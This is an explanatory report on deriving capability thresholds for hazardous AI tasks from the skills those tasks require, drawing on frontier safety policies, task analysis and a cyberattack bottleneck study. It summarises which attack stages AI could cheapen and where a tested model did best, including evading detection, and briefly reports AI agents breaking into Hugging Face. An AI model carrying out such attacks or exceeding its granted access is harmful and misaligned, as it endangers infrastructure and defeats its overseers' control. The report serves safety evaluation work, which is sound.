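# Setting Capability Thresholds for Hazardous Tasks from the Skills They Require

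## What a capability threshold is and why it is built from skills

A capability threshold is a level of ability, fixed in advance, at which an AI developer or a regulator treats a system as able to perform a hazardous task or to help decisively with it. Thresholds cover a small number of grave tasks, such as making a biological or chemical weapon or attacking the computer systems that run a country's infrastructure. Developers of frontier AI (the most capable current general-purpose models) publish thresholds in their safety policies, test new models against them, and promise certain precautions once a model reaches one. Letting an amateur try to build a weapon with a model's help would be too dangerous a test, so a threshold has to be based on something people can measure safely, and the natural candidates are the skills the task requires.

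### What hangs on a threshold

At the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, 16 companies agreed to identify the thresholds at which severe risks from a model would be intolerable unless adequately reduced. They could define these by capabilities, estimated risk or other factors, and most have chosen capabilities. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) cites a count by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates frontier models. Of twelve published safety policies, nine contained capability thresholds, nine gave conditions for halting deployment, and eight gave conditions for halting development. Legislators have also begun to require thresholds, in the EU AI Act and California's SB 53.

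The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes these policies as built on "if-then commitments", in which the developer chooses beforehand how it will respond if a model reaches the threshold. The response may be tighter security around the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model, which a thief could copy), release to vetted users only, or a pause.

In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported preliminary evidence that Astra, an unreleased model, might meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity in the company's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI strengthened its monitoring and security because of this evidence and an earlier incident in which its own agents had broken into the company Hugging Face. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*,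 estimated that the new monitoring added about 20% in computing overhead. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that the model did meet the threshold because, with the right tools and access, it could find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Astra was the first model OpenAI placed at this level, and the classification made stronger safeguards mandatory.

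The precautions began while the evidence was still preliminary, which is not unusual. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, several developers announced in 2025 that a new model had set off an early warning, or that they could not rule out that further tests would show it had crossed a threshold. Evidence that a model still falls short of a threshold therefore matters at least as much as evidence that it has crossed one, and a useful threshold has to allow for both.

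### Tolerated harm and dangerous ability

A risk threshold, by contrast, is a tolerated level of harm, stated as a likelihood and a severity. Older industries have many of them. In American aviation, failures that would prevent safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. In the British nuclear industry, the risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above one in ten thousand per plant-year and broadly acceptable below one in a million. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) collects these figures and sketches an equivalent for AI, in which the likelihood that cybercriminals use a system to cause a given amount of economic damage must not rise by more than a given number of percentage points. Such a rule does not specify what the system can do, while a capability threshold alone does not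 account for how many people would misuse the ability or how well society could defend itself.

Koessler and colleagues think risk thresholds are better in principle than capability thresholds but, for now, work less well in practice. A risk threshold concerns harm itself, whereas a capability may turn out to be harmless. It also lets a company measure biological and cyber dangers in one unit, such as expected deaths, so that it doesn't accidentally treat one more strictly than the other. And a company that has stated its limit beforehand will find it harder to decide afterwards that whatever risk it has found is acceptable. But risk is hard to estimate. There is little data from past incidents, and nobody understands well why AI systems fail. The necessary information is also split between developers, who know what their models can do, and governments, which hold the intelligence about who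 might misuse them. Companies also have a motive to produce low estimates, and so much uncertainty gives them room to do so. Capability tests are uncertain too, but much less so.

Koessler and colleagues propose using risk thresholds to set capability thresholds, and capability thresholds to make decisions about models. Regulators, or companies if regulators do not, first define the risk threshold. Analysts then develop a risk model, which traces the pathways from a model's capabilities to harm, and use it to find the level of capability at which the estimated risk would exceed the risk threshold if there were no safeguards. That level becomes the capability threshold. The developer then tests the model and bases its decision entirely or almost entirely on how the result compares with the capability threshold. Similarly, American nuclear regulators use safety goals to judge which requirements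 to place on power plants.

Under the proposal, risk thresholds should inform the choice of capability thresholds but not determine it, because risk estimates are still so poor. A company could keep a capability threshold that is estimated to permit too much risk if it has good reason to distrust the estimate. This seems methodologically sound, but it gives companies back some of the discretion that risk thresholds were meant to remove, since a company that dislikes an estimate can usually find some reason to distrust it. Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators verify companies' estimates or require outside assessors. That would help, but it would also put much of the difficulty back on the regulator.

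Practitioners have a further reason to decide by capability. In *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?*, Gekker, Segal and colleagues (2025) want a threshold that is reasonably convenient to measure, corresponds closely to a particular threat, and lets experts agree from the test results whether the model exceeded it. The last property is why they side with Koessler and colleagues. Experts can argue while they design the threshold, but a dispute does far more damage once the results are in and a release depends on them.

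*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) objects that capability thresholds are proxies for risk. It says they mostly show that harm is possible and often neglect the circumstances that make it likely, such as the threat landscape, which makes safeguards harder to justify and calibrate. This is a good objection to a threshold set without a risk model, but it has less force when a risk model links the level of ability to a level of harm, as the 2024 proposal calls for. However, *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) still finds developers' definitions largely qualitative or based on capabilities, which suggests that few developers have started from a stated level of tolerated harm.

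### Relative to what, and for whom

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind, places a capability threshold at the level where a person or group with the model becomes considerably more able to do severe harm, "relative to existing tools". Talk of "dangerous capabilities" tends to hide this comparison. If a search engine and a textbook already help a person as much as the model would, the model is below the threshold, however much information it can provide. Because tools and defences change, a threshold that was right last year may be wrong now, and Shah and colleagues expect developers to revise theirs regularly.

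A comparison with existing tools needs to list which tools count as existing. Koessler and colleagues point out that the baseline might include or exclude current AI systems, and that it might include those of competitors. They are particularly wary of letting a company count the systems it expects its competitors to release, because each company could then justify behaving recklessly by saying that the others will.

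A threshold also needs to specify an actor, who is identified in the threat model, a description of who could cause which harm, to whom and by what means. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024), which sets out how to argue that a system is not capable enough to be dangerous in cyberspace, uses the example of a technical non-expert who gets help finding and exploiting weaknesses in critical national infrastructure. The abilities that matter depend on the actor. Gekker and colleagues consider a software developer who works inside the targeted infrastructure. This person can already program and knows the target, so a model's help with either adds little, and the analyst should look at the parts of the task that the insider could not manage alone. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) compares published cyber thresholds, some of which specify how skilled the assisted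 person is, while others specify only the harm.

### Why ability has to be inferred from parts

Evaluators cannot directly test whether a model enables the harm described in a threat model, because carrying out the task would be too dangerous. Shah and colleagues remark that evaluators can observe whether AI help gets an amateur through a multiple-choice test on part of the process of building a biological weapon, but not whether the amateur can build one. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* notes that the law is also an obstacle, for both weapons and cyberattacks. Even a harmless simulation of the task may cost too much to repeat for every model. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) has proposed "limit evals", the hardest tests that anyone could run in principle, such as having a model guide an amateur through the whole of a safe task as difficult as producing a weapon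 of mass destruction. Such a test would be closely tied to the threshold, but it would be difficult and expensive, and most evaluations use much easier tasks.

Timing is another, less obvious reason to build a threshold from skills. A test of the whole task gives its clearest result when the model succeeds, and the developer should have safeguards in place before then. Shah and colleagues describe leaving a safety buffer, in which the developer picks a test result that indicates the model is still some months, or some amount of training computation, away from the threshold. This requires a measure that rises before the model can do the whole task, and partial abilities provide one.

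General measures of a model's power would take less work to apply. The EU AI Act singles out models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations, and Koessler and colleagues accept such figures as a first filter. In November 2026, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that developers agree on a common ceiling for capability. One measure he suggested was perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts the next piece of text. But as Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026) explains, perplexity does not by itself show whether a model is good at a given task, and training after the initial stage can add abilities without changing the perplexity measured at that stage. A ceiling of this kind might slow the whole field down, but a developer could not use it to work out which hazardous tasks its model is close to being able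 to do.

In this report, a skill is an ability that a task draws on and that testers can examine separately from the task. A route is one way of completing the task from start to finish. Suppose a woman wants to visit a friend across town and can either drive or cycle. Driving requires handling a car, cycling requires riding a bicycle, and both require finding the house. Finding the house is a necessary skill because every route requires it, while handling a car is not, because she could cycle. Handling a car and finding the house are together sufficient because they are enough to complete one route.

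An examiner can judge whether a person is able to reach a house by testing her skills, without ever seeing her travel. If she cannot find the house, she will not arrive. If she fails a driving test, the examiner can conclude very little until someone has checked whether she can ride a bicycle instead. If she can both drive and find the house, she can get there, provided that the examiner's list of skills was complete and that she can use both skills at once.

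Developers already reason in the first of these ways. In what the Frontier Model Forum calls a bottleneck assessment, experts identify abilities that an actor lacks and would need to cause severe harm, and the developer argues that the risk is low because the model lacks at least one of them. Since the ability itself may be hazardous to test, the evidence usually comes from a proxy task, which is a safe and measurable substitute. *Safety case template for frontier AI* requires the developer to explain why failure at the proxy is good evidence that the model lacks the ability. The argument also depends on the ability being necessary for harm. The Frontier Model Forum gives the example of a model that fails at devising new biological threats but might still help an attacker in ways that nobody tested.

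### The two errors

A threshold can be too high, so that a dangerous system passes as safe, or too low, so that restrictions fall on a system that could do no serious harm. Koessler and colleagues, writing about risk thresholds, call these errors false negatives and false positives, and observe that either can arise because the threshold is in the wrong place or because the measurement is inaccurate. The same holds for capability thresholds.

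Mistakes about which skills a task requires can make the threshold too high or too low. It will be too high if an analyst overlooks a route to completing the task, or treats a skill as necessary when some route does without it, because the threshold will then require an ability that the system does not need. If the analyst treats a set of skills as sufficient when the task demands more, the threshold will be too low, and a system that cannot finish the task will cross it. Considering only capability also tends to make thresholds stricter, since malicious actors may have no access to the model or society may have strengthened its defences in the meantime.

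Clearing a dangerous system may lead to deaths, and a developer that has published the weights cannot take them back. The harms of restricting a safe system are easier to overlook. Users lose the benefits of the restricted model, and monitoring takes computing power and blocks some innocent requests. Gekker and colleagues add that needless restrictions may make people distrust an evaluation and so miss a real danger later.

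The Frontier Model Forum remarks that developers may prefer to send too many models for further assessment, because missing a harmful capability is worse than running some extra tests. That is surely true, but it does not necessarily justify the same caution when the response is a long pause, which is more burdensome than extra tests. Let *M* be the loss from clearing a dangerous system (a miss), *F* the loss from restricting a harmless one (a false alarm), and *p* the probability that the system is dangerous. Restriction has the lower expected loss when *pM* is greater than (1 − *p*)*F*, or equivalently when *p* is greater than *F*/(*F* + *M*). If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the developer should restrict the system once the probability of danger passes 1%. If a miss is only nine times as bad, the threshold is 10%. A more burdensome response therefore calls for a higher threshold,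 and a developer may reasonably have different thresholds for different responses. Koessler and colleagues recommend a larger margin of safety for more serious and irreversible harms, which in these terms means a larger *M*.

To derive a threshold from skills, analysts specify the task and the actor, then break the task into skills. They identify the smallest sets of skills sufficient for the task, look for routes they have missed, and use probabilities and a tolerated level of risk to decide which sets should count. Testers then choose tests and pass marks for the skills, and compare the predictions with attempts at safe versions of the whole task. The result provides a basis for judging the thresholds that developers have published.

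## Specifying the task and breaking it into skills

An analyst has to specify a task before breaking it into skills. The skills needed to "attack a power grid" depend on who is attacking, what they already have, and how much damage would count as success. An amateur with a laptop faces a different task from an engineer in the grid's control room.

### What to settle first

*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (2026), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), compares carrying out a hazardous task to climbing a ladder towards a gate. The actor reaches the gate when a particular harmful outcome becomes feasible. The rungs are whatever helps the actor climb, such as expertise, money, materials, access and staff. A state laboratory starts near the top and an amateur near the bottom. A model can add some of the missing rungs, so an evaluation has to establish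 which ones the actor already had and which are still missing with the model's help.

The choice of outcome determines where the task ends. A model can write propaganda in any quantity, as CSIS observes, but political influence also requires an audience that trusts the source. An analyst who defines the outcome as a large volume of persuasive text may list writing as the only skill, and will then set the threshold too low, because changing how people vote also requires finding and keeping an audience.

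The specification needs a separate entry for the actor's resources because they are not skills. For example, a model can explain uranium enrichment but cannot supply centrifuges. If the specification lists a laboratory, the analyst can assume the actor has one. Otherwise, getting access to a laboratory is part of the task and requires additional skills, which are easy to leave out.

Time and the number of attempts are easier to forget. A system that completes a task once in ten tries will probably fail on a single try, but over 22 independent tries, the probability of at least one success is 1 − 0.9<sup>22</sup>, or about 90%. The extra tries matter a great deal if the actor can fail unnoticed for a week, but little if the first failure exposes them. A success rate can therefore be compared with a threat only when we know how many tries the actor would have. The budget for each try matters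 as well. In its March 2024 example protocol for evaluating autonomous systems, METR recommends allowing a system a computation budget of at least twice what human labour on the same task would cost.

The analyst also has to decide whether the system assists a person or acts alone. A system that assists can rely on its user's skills, but one acting alone must have or obtain every skill on at least one route. METR's protocol covers systems that act alone, including those that a human starts or that hire or manipulate people, provided that humans are not the bottleneck. METR warns that such a protocol would miss a model that is dangerous only because of the advice it gives. The appropriate score also differs between the two cases. Gekker and colleagues describe a cybersecurity benchmark by Zhang and colleagues that records whether a model finished the whole task unguided and, separately, its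 average success on the subtasks. They consider the first score suitable for autonomous systems and the second for systems that help a human attacker.

### The insider

The software developer in the first section, who is employed at a piece of critical infrastructure, comes from a worked example by Gekker and colleagues at the security company Pattern Labs. In the example, an official must decide whether to allow deployment of a system that might enable developers without security training to attack such infrastructure. The analysts first ask how the official will use the results of their analysis. They assume that experts will interpret the results, and that the official cares only about the coming year and one country. These assumptions remove some work, since a country without nuclear plants needs no nuclear scenario. The analysts then restrict the actor to developers employed at the target.

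The developer would probably act from within the network, so reconnaissance from outside can now be excluded, along with programming and knowledge of the target. The remaining skill, which is the critical capability in this example, is the ability to move from one computer in the network to more important ones and still run malicious code on them.

Skills that drop out are still necessary for the attack, but the model doesn't have to contribute them because the analysts assume the developer can. The analysts combine the two contributions when they search for minimal sets. The assumption can fail. An outsider with the same model might lack the skills to carry out the attack, and an insider who writes office software may know less about the control systems than the analysts suppose. If the system acts alone, no skills drop out, because it must supply them all.

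Gekker and colleagues recommend choosing among the remaining skills by looking for bottlenecks for the actor, the most challenging parts of the work, and abilities that let an attack grow substantially in scale. These often overlap, but not always. The actor may have mastered years ago the part that people in general find hardest. Writing ten thousand personal messages isn't hard, but a model that does it in an hour lets one attacker reach more people.

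They then consider where to put the threshold. Malicious code that basic security products catch will probably do little damage in a monitored network, so a threshold might require code that can move through the network with a high probability of escaping notice. In their worked example, they set the threshold at a system that can produce code that spreads and does damage 10% of the time, and they suggest testing it against the security products that the country's infrastructure uses or will use next year. This threshold has the three properties they ask for: it is convenient to measure, it corresponds to the threat, and experts should agree on which side of it a result of 4% or 30% falls. But they give no reason in the example for choosing 10% rather than 2%. The figure is a working assumption, and it could be wrong even if experts agree on which systems exceed it.

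### Stages, subgoals and demands

The most obvious way to break down a task is into stages over time. Lockheed Martin's widely used Cyberattack Chain divides an attack into reconnaissance, weaponization, delivery, exploitation, installation, command and control, and actions on objectives. Investigators can recognise these stages in the records of real attacks, and defenders can decide where to intervene. But stages are awkward units for setting a threshold, because a stage may require several abilities, and the same ability, such as writing working code, may be needed in most of them.

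A second way is to build a tree of goals. John Annett, Keith Duncan and others developed hierarchical task analysis in the 1960s, originally to train people who controlled processes in steel and petrochemical plants. *Hierarchical Task Analysis* (Annett, 2003) explains that the method starts with goals rather than actions because people may pursue the same goal by different routes as circumstances change. The analyst states the overall goal as a state of affairs and asks what objective evidence would show that someone had reached it. The analyst then divides the goal into subgoals, and divides those in turn. At each level a plan specifies how the subgoals combine. It may be a fixed sequence, a choice that depends on conditions, or an instruction to pursue several subgoals at once.

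Annett reproduces an analysis of a supermarket checkout. The cashier sets up the till, deals with customers' purchases, closes the till at the end of the shift, and cleans the conveyor or calls a supervisor when necessary. Dealing with purchases divides into six operations, one of which is pricing the items. Pricing divides into four operations, including entering the price, which divides again according to whether the cashier scans a bar code, keys in a code, types the price by hand, or weighs loose goods and uses a special sheet.

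The plans matter at least as much as the boxes. *Hierarchical Task Analysis*, a guide from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), gives "do A, or do B and do C" as a possible plan. This describes two routes, one through A and the other through B and C. An analyst who copied the boxes but not the plan would list A, B and C as requirements, and would wrongly conclude that a system unable to do A could not complete the task.

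Annett also gives a way to check the tree. The parts of an operation should not overlap, and together they should make up the whole operation. The second condition matters more for setting a threshold, because omitting a subgoal makes an incomplete set of skills look sufficient.

Even a complete tree lists steps rather than the skills they require. In the checkout example, "Obtain payment" is a step, and the skills it requires appear in the analyst's notes on training, which mention telling types of card apart and recognising forged banknotes and coins. The notes also record that some cashiers lack the skill of asking whether a customer wants help with packing, though this looks too trivial to analyse. More generally, *Cognitive task analysis* (2006) describes traditional task analysis as adequate for describing a task's physical steps but often inadequate for describing the mental processes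 it requires.

AI agents face a similar gap. *Imagine Before Acting* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that search a library of written skills for the ones they need. Task descriptions mostly state objectives, such as producing a report, while the skill documents describe abilities, such as extracting text from a file, so a search that matches the wording can overlook a useful skill. The paper's remedy is to infer the required abilities before searching. An analyst with a threat model has to do much the same. One way is to take each subgoal at the bottom of the tree and ask what a person who failed at it would have lacked. If the answer is the same for two subgoals, they share a skill.

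A third method ignores stages and subgoals and rates the whole task on general scales. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025; published in *Nature* in April 2026) uses 18 scales of demand. Eleven cover mental abilities, such as logical reasoning or understanding other minds, and five cover areas of knowledge. The last two measure how unusual an item is and how much of it there is. Each scale runs from 0, meaning no demand of that kind, to "5 or above". A language model assigns the ratings by following written rubrics, which made it possible to rate 16,108 test items drawn from 63 tasks.

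Zhou and colleagues then estimate a system's abilities on the same scales so that they can compare the two profiles. In their example, a system has abilities of (1, 2, 4, 2) and an item has demands of (0, 4, 1, 0). They predict failure because the system has an ability of 2 on the second scale and the item demands 4. The system's surplus on the third scale does not make up for this shortfall.

A capability threshold needs this kind of comparison. A route's requirement profile lists the lowest level of each skill that the route requires, and a system can complete the route only if it and the actor together reach every level in the profile. Zhou and colleagues report that their demand ratings predicted success on individual items better than predictors built from the text of the items or from fine-tuned models, especially on unfamiliar tasks. However, they got the best predictions by training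 a separate statistical model on the ratings, and they prefer this to comparing the profiles directly. Direct comparison shows clearly why a system failed, but it predicts failure less reliably than the trained model.

The larger uncertainty is whether general scales can describe a hazardous task at all. The team's *ADELE technical blog* argues that all cognitive tasks share common ground, which a moderate number of basic abilities may capture. If so, an analyst could rate a new threat without inventing a list of skills for it. But the study rated test questions for language models, whereas a hazardous task may last for months and involve equipment. A high grade for "knowledge of natural science" also seems unlikely to separate the few people who could carry out a given laboratory procedure from the many scientists who could not. For now the scales seem more useful as a check on a tree, since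 a high demand that matches nothing in the tree suggests that the tree is missing something.

*Scales++* (2025), which uses 16 of the dimensions to choose small but informative sets of test items, describes its ratings from 0 to 5 as showing how much an ability contributes to success. Such a rating doesn't give the minimum level of the ability that a task requires. Good mental arithmetic contributes a lot to running a market stall, for example, but a stallholder with a calculator can manage without it. A threshold built from these ratings would treat helpful skills as necessary and so might be too high.

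### Google DeepMind's bottleneck analysis

Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, broke cyberattacks into stages to decide what to test. Their premise is that AI threatens cybersecurity mainly by making expensive parts of an attack cheap. They propose tracking the cost of a "basket" of typical attacks, much as statisticians measure inflation by tracking the price of a basket of groceries.

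To choose attacks for the basket, they analysed more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, which Google's Threat Intelligence Group had catalogued, along with records of other incidents. They selected seven types of attack based on how frequent and severe they were and how likely AI was to help: phishing (deceptive messages), malware, denial of service (overwhelming a service until it stops working), man-in-the-middle attacks (intercepting communications), SQL injection and cross-site scripting (both of which target websites), and zero-day attacks (using flaws unknown to the defenders).

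Rodriguez and colleagues then looked for the bottlenecks. They consulted detailed reconstructions of past breaches and asked ten of Google's offensive security experts to estimate what it would cost a colleague of median skill, working without AI, to repeat thirteen major attacks carried out since 2010. For each stage, the experts gave a range of working days and expenses and said how confident they were in it. For seven of the attacks, two experts made independent estimates and then read each other's reasoning. For the other six, one expert made an estimate and a second commented on it. The researchers converted working days to dollars at a salary of $500,000 and counted a stage as a bottleneck if it made up at least 10% of the attack's cost.

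| Stage | Attacks in which it was a bottleneck (of 13) | Average share of cost | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaponization | 9 | 35.9% | $206,700 |
| Reconnaissance | 7 | 19.2% | $44,800 |
| Actions on objectives | 5 | 17.6% | $525,000 |
| Exploitation | 4 | 9.8% | $19,300 |
| Delivery | 4 | 8.3% | $15,800 |
| Command and control | 3 | 6.4% | $17,300 |
| Installation | 2 | 3.2% | $8,300 |

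Weaponization ranks clearly highest in both frequency and share, but the averages are sensitive to individual attacks. Without SolarWinds, a 2020 espionage campaign, the average cost of actions on objectives falls from $525,000 to $16,500. The sample has only thirteen attacks, and employees of one company made all the estimates.

A bottleneck in this sense also depends on which attacker the analyst imagines. Installation may take a Google expert very little time but be beyond an amateur, whose bottleneck would then be a stage that the table puts last. The method shows where AI could save a competent attacker the most effort, but not which skills are necessary. An analyst concerned with amateurs would have to repeat the survey with an amateur in mind.

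Bottlenecks also change as AI lowers the cost of some stages. Suppose an attack's costs match the average shares in the table, and AI makes weaponization free. The attack now costs about 64% of what it did. Delivery, which was 8% of the original total and not a bottleneck, is about 13% of the new total and has become one. An evaluation that keeps testing only the old bottlenecks will therefore miss the new ones.

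Rodriguez and colleagues chose 50 unpublished challenges from Pattern Labs that tested the bottleneck skills, and gave them to an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash. In each challenge the model had to find a hidden piece of text, using no more than 30 commands. It solved 11 of the 50: both of the challenges that checked only whether it could follow instructions, four of the eight easy ones, four of the 28 medium ones and one of the 12 hard ones. The researchers concluded that the model could not give attackers any breakthrough capability. That is now a historical result about an early 2025 model, and OpenAI placed Astra at its Critical level in 2026.

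The differences between skills are still informative, and the model's overall success rate of 22% hides them. The model succeeded 40% of the time at operational security, which includes avoiding detection, and 30% at developing malware, but only 11% at gathering information and 6% at exploiting vulnerabilities. Rodriguez and colleagues note that cyber evaluations had concentrated on exploitation and often neglected evasion, where this model did best. Going through the stages one by one revealed that gap, which is perhaps the best argument for breaking a task down by time, even if the final list consists of skills.

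### How finely to cut

Any subgoal can be divided further, so the analyst needs a rule for when to stop. In 1967, Annett and Duncan proposed stopping when *p* × *c* is acceptably small, where *p* is the probability of failing at an operation and *c* is the cost of the failure. Suppose that a cashier enters a wrong price for one customer in 100, at an average cost of £2, and accepts a forged £50 note from one customer in 500. The expected losses are £0.02 and £0.10 per customer, so the analyst should look more closely at payment before price entry.

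The rule needs adjusting for thresholds, because the analyst is not trying to help the attacker avoid failure. It makes more sense to let *p* be the probability of misjudging whether a system can do this part of the task, and *c* the seriousness of the misclassification that would follow. Parts that every current model can plainly do, or that the actor will do unaided, then need no further division. The analyst concentrates on parts where competent judges are unsure and the answer would change the system's classification.

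If the pieces are too large, test results are hard to interpret. Gekker and colleagues note that "malicious code creation" and writing code that evades the three most common security products are very different skills, although both might appear under one heading. If the pieces are too small, there may be too many to test. Finding software vulnerabilities could count as one skill or as a separate skill for each type of vulnerability, but covering every type would require an impractically large set of tests. Very small pieces also tend to describe only one way of reaching the goal. "Scan the bar code" is more precise than "enter the price", but it leaves out cashiers who type the price instead.

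How much detail a task analysis needs depends on who performs the task. Annett notes that a training programme for novices requires far more detail than an analysis of how experienced operators would cope with new equipment. AI systems fit neither description. Zhou and colleagues note that these systems can solve very hard college mathematics but still struggle with some basic arithmetic. An analyst therefore cannot safely omit a part of the task just because any competent human would find it trivial.

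### Overlap, disagreement and unspoken knowledge

Skills can overlap even when the steps of a task do not. Microsoft's *Predicting and explaining AI model performance* gives the example of a benchmark based on civil service examinations, which was meant to test logical reasoning but also requires other abilities. A system that fails it might reason badly or might lack one of those other abilities. Overlap can also make failures look more independent than they are. If three skills that are tested separately all depend on reading technical documents, a system that reads badly will fail all three tests. The developer may count these failures as three independent reasons to believe the system cannot do the task, even though an improvement in reading alone could remove all of them.

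Gekker and colleagues nevertheless recommend that tests overlap. Each test relies on hidden assumptions about how a model will approach a problem, so a capable model may fail one for an irrelevant reason, and a second test of the same ability can reveal the mistake. Measuring one skill several times is useful as long as nobody counts the measurements as several skills.

Experts will often disagree about what a task requires. Annett advises analysts to discuss incompatible goals with the people involved rather than impose a solution. He also notes that operators who share a purpose may have different plans, and so different subgoals. This second possibility deserves more attention than it usually gets in setting thresholds. If one expert says a task requires skill A and another says it requires skill B, they may be describing two routes. The analysis should then include both, joined by "or",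 because giving each skill a middling weight as a compromise would describe neither route. Having experts talk until they reach consensus, as in the Google survey, suits estimating costs better than listing requirements.

Experts also leave out knowledge they do not realize they have. Annett recalls an industrial task in which even skilled operators could not say what cues they used for an important decision. When researchers blocked different sources of information in turn, they found that an operator had unconsciously relied on the sound of the machinery rather than the sight of the product. Interviews would have put the wrong skill on the list. Such tacit knowledge, which people use but cannot state, is likely to matter most in physical work.

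CSIS cites a biology study in which non-experts using a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible laboratory protocol compared with people who had only the internet. It also cites a trial in which 153 participants did the laboratory work themselves, and mid-2025 models had no significant effect on whether they completed its several stages. Tacit technique is one possible explanation, but the studies measured different things, and a null result in a trial of that size does not rule out a modest effect. Whatever the cause, an analyst who looked only at written protocols could not have seen the difference.

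Leaving out a tacit skill can make the threshold too low, but not every skill an expert relies on belongs on the list. For example, an expert might monitor machinery by ear, but a sensor could detect the same sounds, so a route that uses a sensor does not require that skill.

### Skills that join the parts

Integrating skills are the abilities that join the parts of a task, such as planning, keeping track of progress and recovering from errors. A cashier who can price goods, take payment and clean a conveyor may still be unable to run a checkout. If something spills halfway through a customer's shopping, the cashier has to stop, deal with it and resume without charging for anything twice. Integrating skills are easy to leave off a list because no box in the tree corresponds to them. In Annett's terms, they belong to the plans, which require the operator to know what to do next and sometimes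 to divide attention between several goals.

Gemini 2.0 Flash's failures were largely of this kind. Rodriguez and colleagues report that it often made small syntax errors, which were especially damaging in tasks with many steps. It also fell back on generic strategies or got stuck trying minor variations of a failed approach. None of these weaknesses belongs to a particular stage of an attack, so a list of the seven stages would not have included them.

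*ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (2026) describes a later study by Ritchie and colleagues, in which the failures of twelve models on 150 tasks fell into five levels of competence. The lowest level was using tools reliably. A model that failed there might enter a customer's loyalty status where the tool expected an identification number. Above that was breaking a task into subgoals and carrying them out in order. An evaluator can predict more from a failure by knowing its level, because a system that cannot call a tool correctly has not yet had its planning tested.

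A system that has no trouble with planning may also fail a long task. If it gets each of ten additions right 95% of the time, it will get all ten right only about 60% of the time (0.95<sup>10</sup> ≈ 0.60). Zhou and colleagues call this amalgamation and warn that it leads evaluators to underestimate ability, since ten additions require no more quantitative reasoning than one. Their scale for volume is partly meant to separate this effect from the others.

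*The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) makes a related distinction between long tasks and long attempts. It measures a task's length by the fewest effective actions an ideal performer would need, so an agent that takes 50 actions because it keeps failing at one simple subtask is failing at a short task. The accompanying benchmark lengthens tasks in controlled ways, such as by combining independent tasks into a single workflow. This suggests a practical test for a missing integrating skill. The evaluator multiplies the success rates on the separate parts and compares the product with the success rate on the combined task. If the two agree, the system is just accumulating errors across the parts. If the combined rate is much lower, the system is probably losing track of something, although combining the parts may also have made them harder.

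The length of tasks that a system can complete is an imperfect substitute for a breakdown into skills, although long tasks usually require integrating them. METR's 2024 protocol combined success rates on tasks of different lengths into one number, expressed in hours. In one of its illustrative profiles, a system completes 94% of tasks that take a person several minutes and none that take a week or more, and scores 1.7 hours. In another, a system completes only 70% of the short tasks but 20% of those that take a month, and scores 2.8 hours. In the hands of an actor who can make many attempts and recognise a success, the second system is far more worrying than the difference in scores would suggest. METR wanted to replace the single number with separate scores for abilities such as software development and social engineering.

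An integrating skill, such as planning, should therefore have its own entry in the requirement profile and its own test. Otherwise, a system that can do each part of the task separately will seem able to do the whole task. But a developer could also blame any failure on "poor planning" and use that to dismiss high scores on all the parts, so the entry has to specify an observable level of the skill, such as resuming a task correctly after an interruption.

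Whether the system needs a given skill depends on how the task is specified. A competent user, or fairly simple software around the model, can supply the plan and notice when something has gone wrong. Rodriguez and colleagues, for example, ran Gemini inside a program that handled some errors for it. Poor memory for what it has already tried may stop a system from completing a task alone, but be nearly irrelevant when the system answers questions for a person who keeps notes.

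## Finding the smallest sets of skills that are enough

After listing the skills and the plans that join them by "and" and "or", an analyst must decide which combinations of skills are enough for the task. *Deriving Capability Levels From Evaluation Results*, by Irregular (formerly Pattern Labs), gives a rule for this. An attacker can usually realise a threat model through several combinations of capabilities, each with its own minimum requirements. A system poses the risk if it meets the requirements of any one combination.

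Irregular gives the example of autonomous attacks on large corporate networks. A model that can only write targeted deceptive messages is irrelevant to this threat, but the risk changes dramatically if the model also has a basic knowledge of exploitation and of moving through a network. The article does not explain how to derive such combinations of skills, but the derivation is mostly bookkeeping, as a small invented example can show.

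### From a tree to a list of sets

Pistillo and Stix (2024), in *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing*, compare a dangerous AI capability to a burglar's ability to break into a vault. In our adaptation of their metaphor, a burglar can get into the vault in three ways: by planning a break-in and picking the lock, by planning a break-in and drilling through the door, or by using forged papers to persuade the staff to open it. The skills involved are planning, lock-picking, drilling, persuasion and forgery. We assume for now that a burglar either has a skill or lacks it.

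The goal at the top of the tree is to reach the vault's contents. Below it are two subgoals joined by "or": breaking in and gaining admission. Breaking in requires both planning and opening the door, which takes either lock-picking or drilling. Gaining admission requires both persuasion and forgery. Suppose the analyst has also read about a gang that used both lock-picking and drilling, and adds that combination as a third way to open the door.

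To get from the tree to a list of sets, the analyst starts at the top and replaces each heading with what lies below it:

1. Breaking in, or gaining admission.
2. Planning and opening the door, or persuasion and forgery.
3. Planning and (lock-picking, or drilling, or both), or persuasion and forgery.
4. Planning and lock-picking; or planning and drilling; or planning, lock-picking and drilling; or persuasion and forgery.

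Each of the four sets in the last line is enough to burgle the vault, but the gang's set contains two smaller sets that are also enough. The analyst deletes any set that contains another, and three remain:

- planning and lock-picking
- planning and drilling
- persuasion and forgery

These are the minimal sufficient sets. Each has enough skills for the burglar to do the task, but would not if any one skill were removed.

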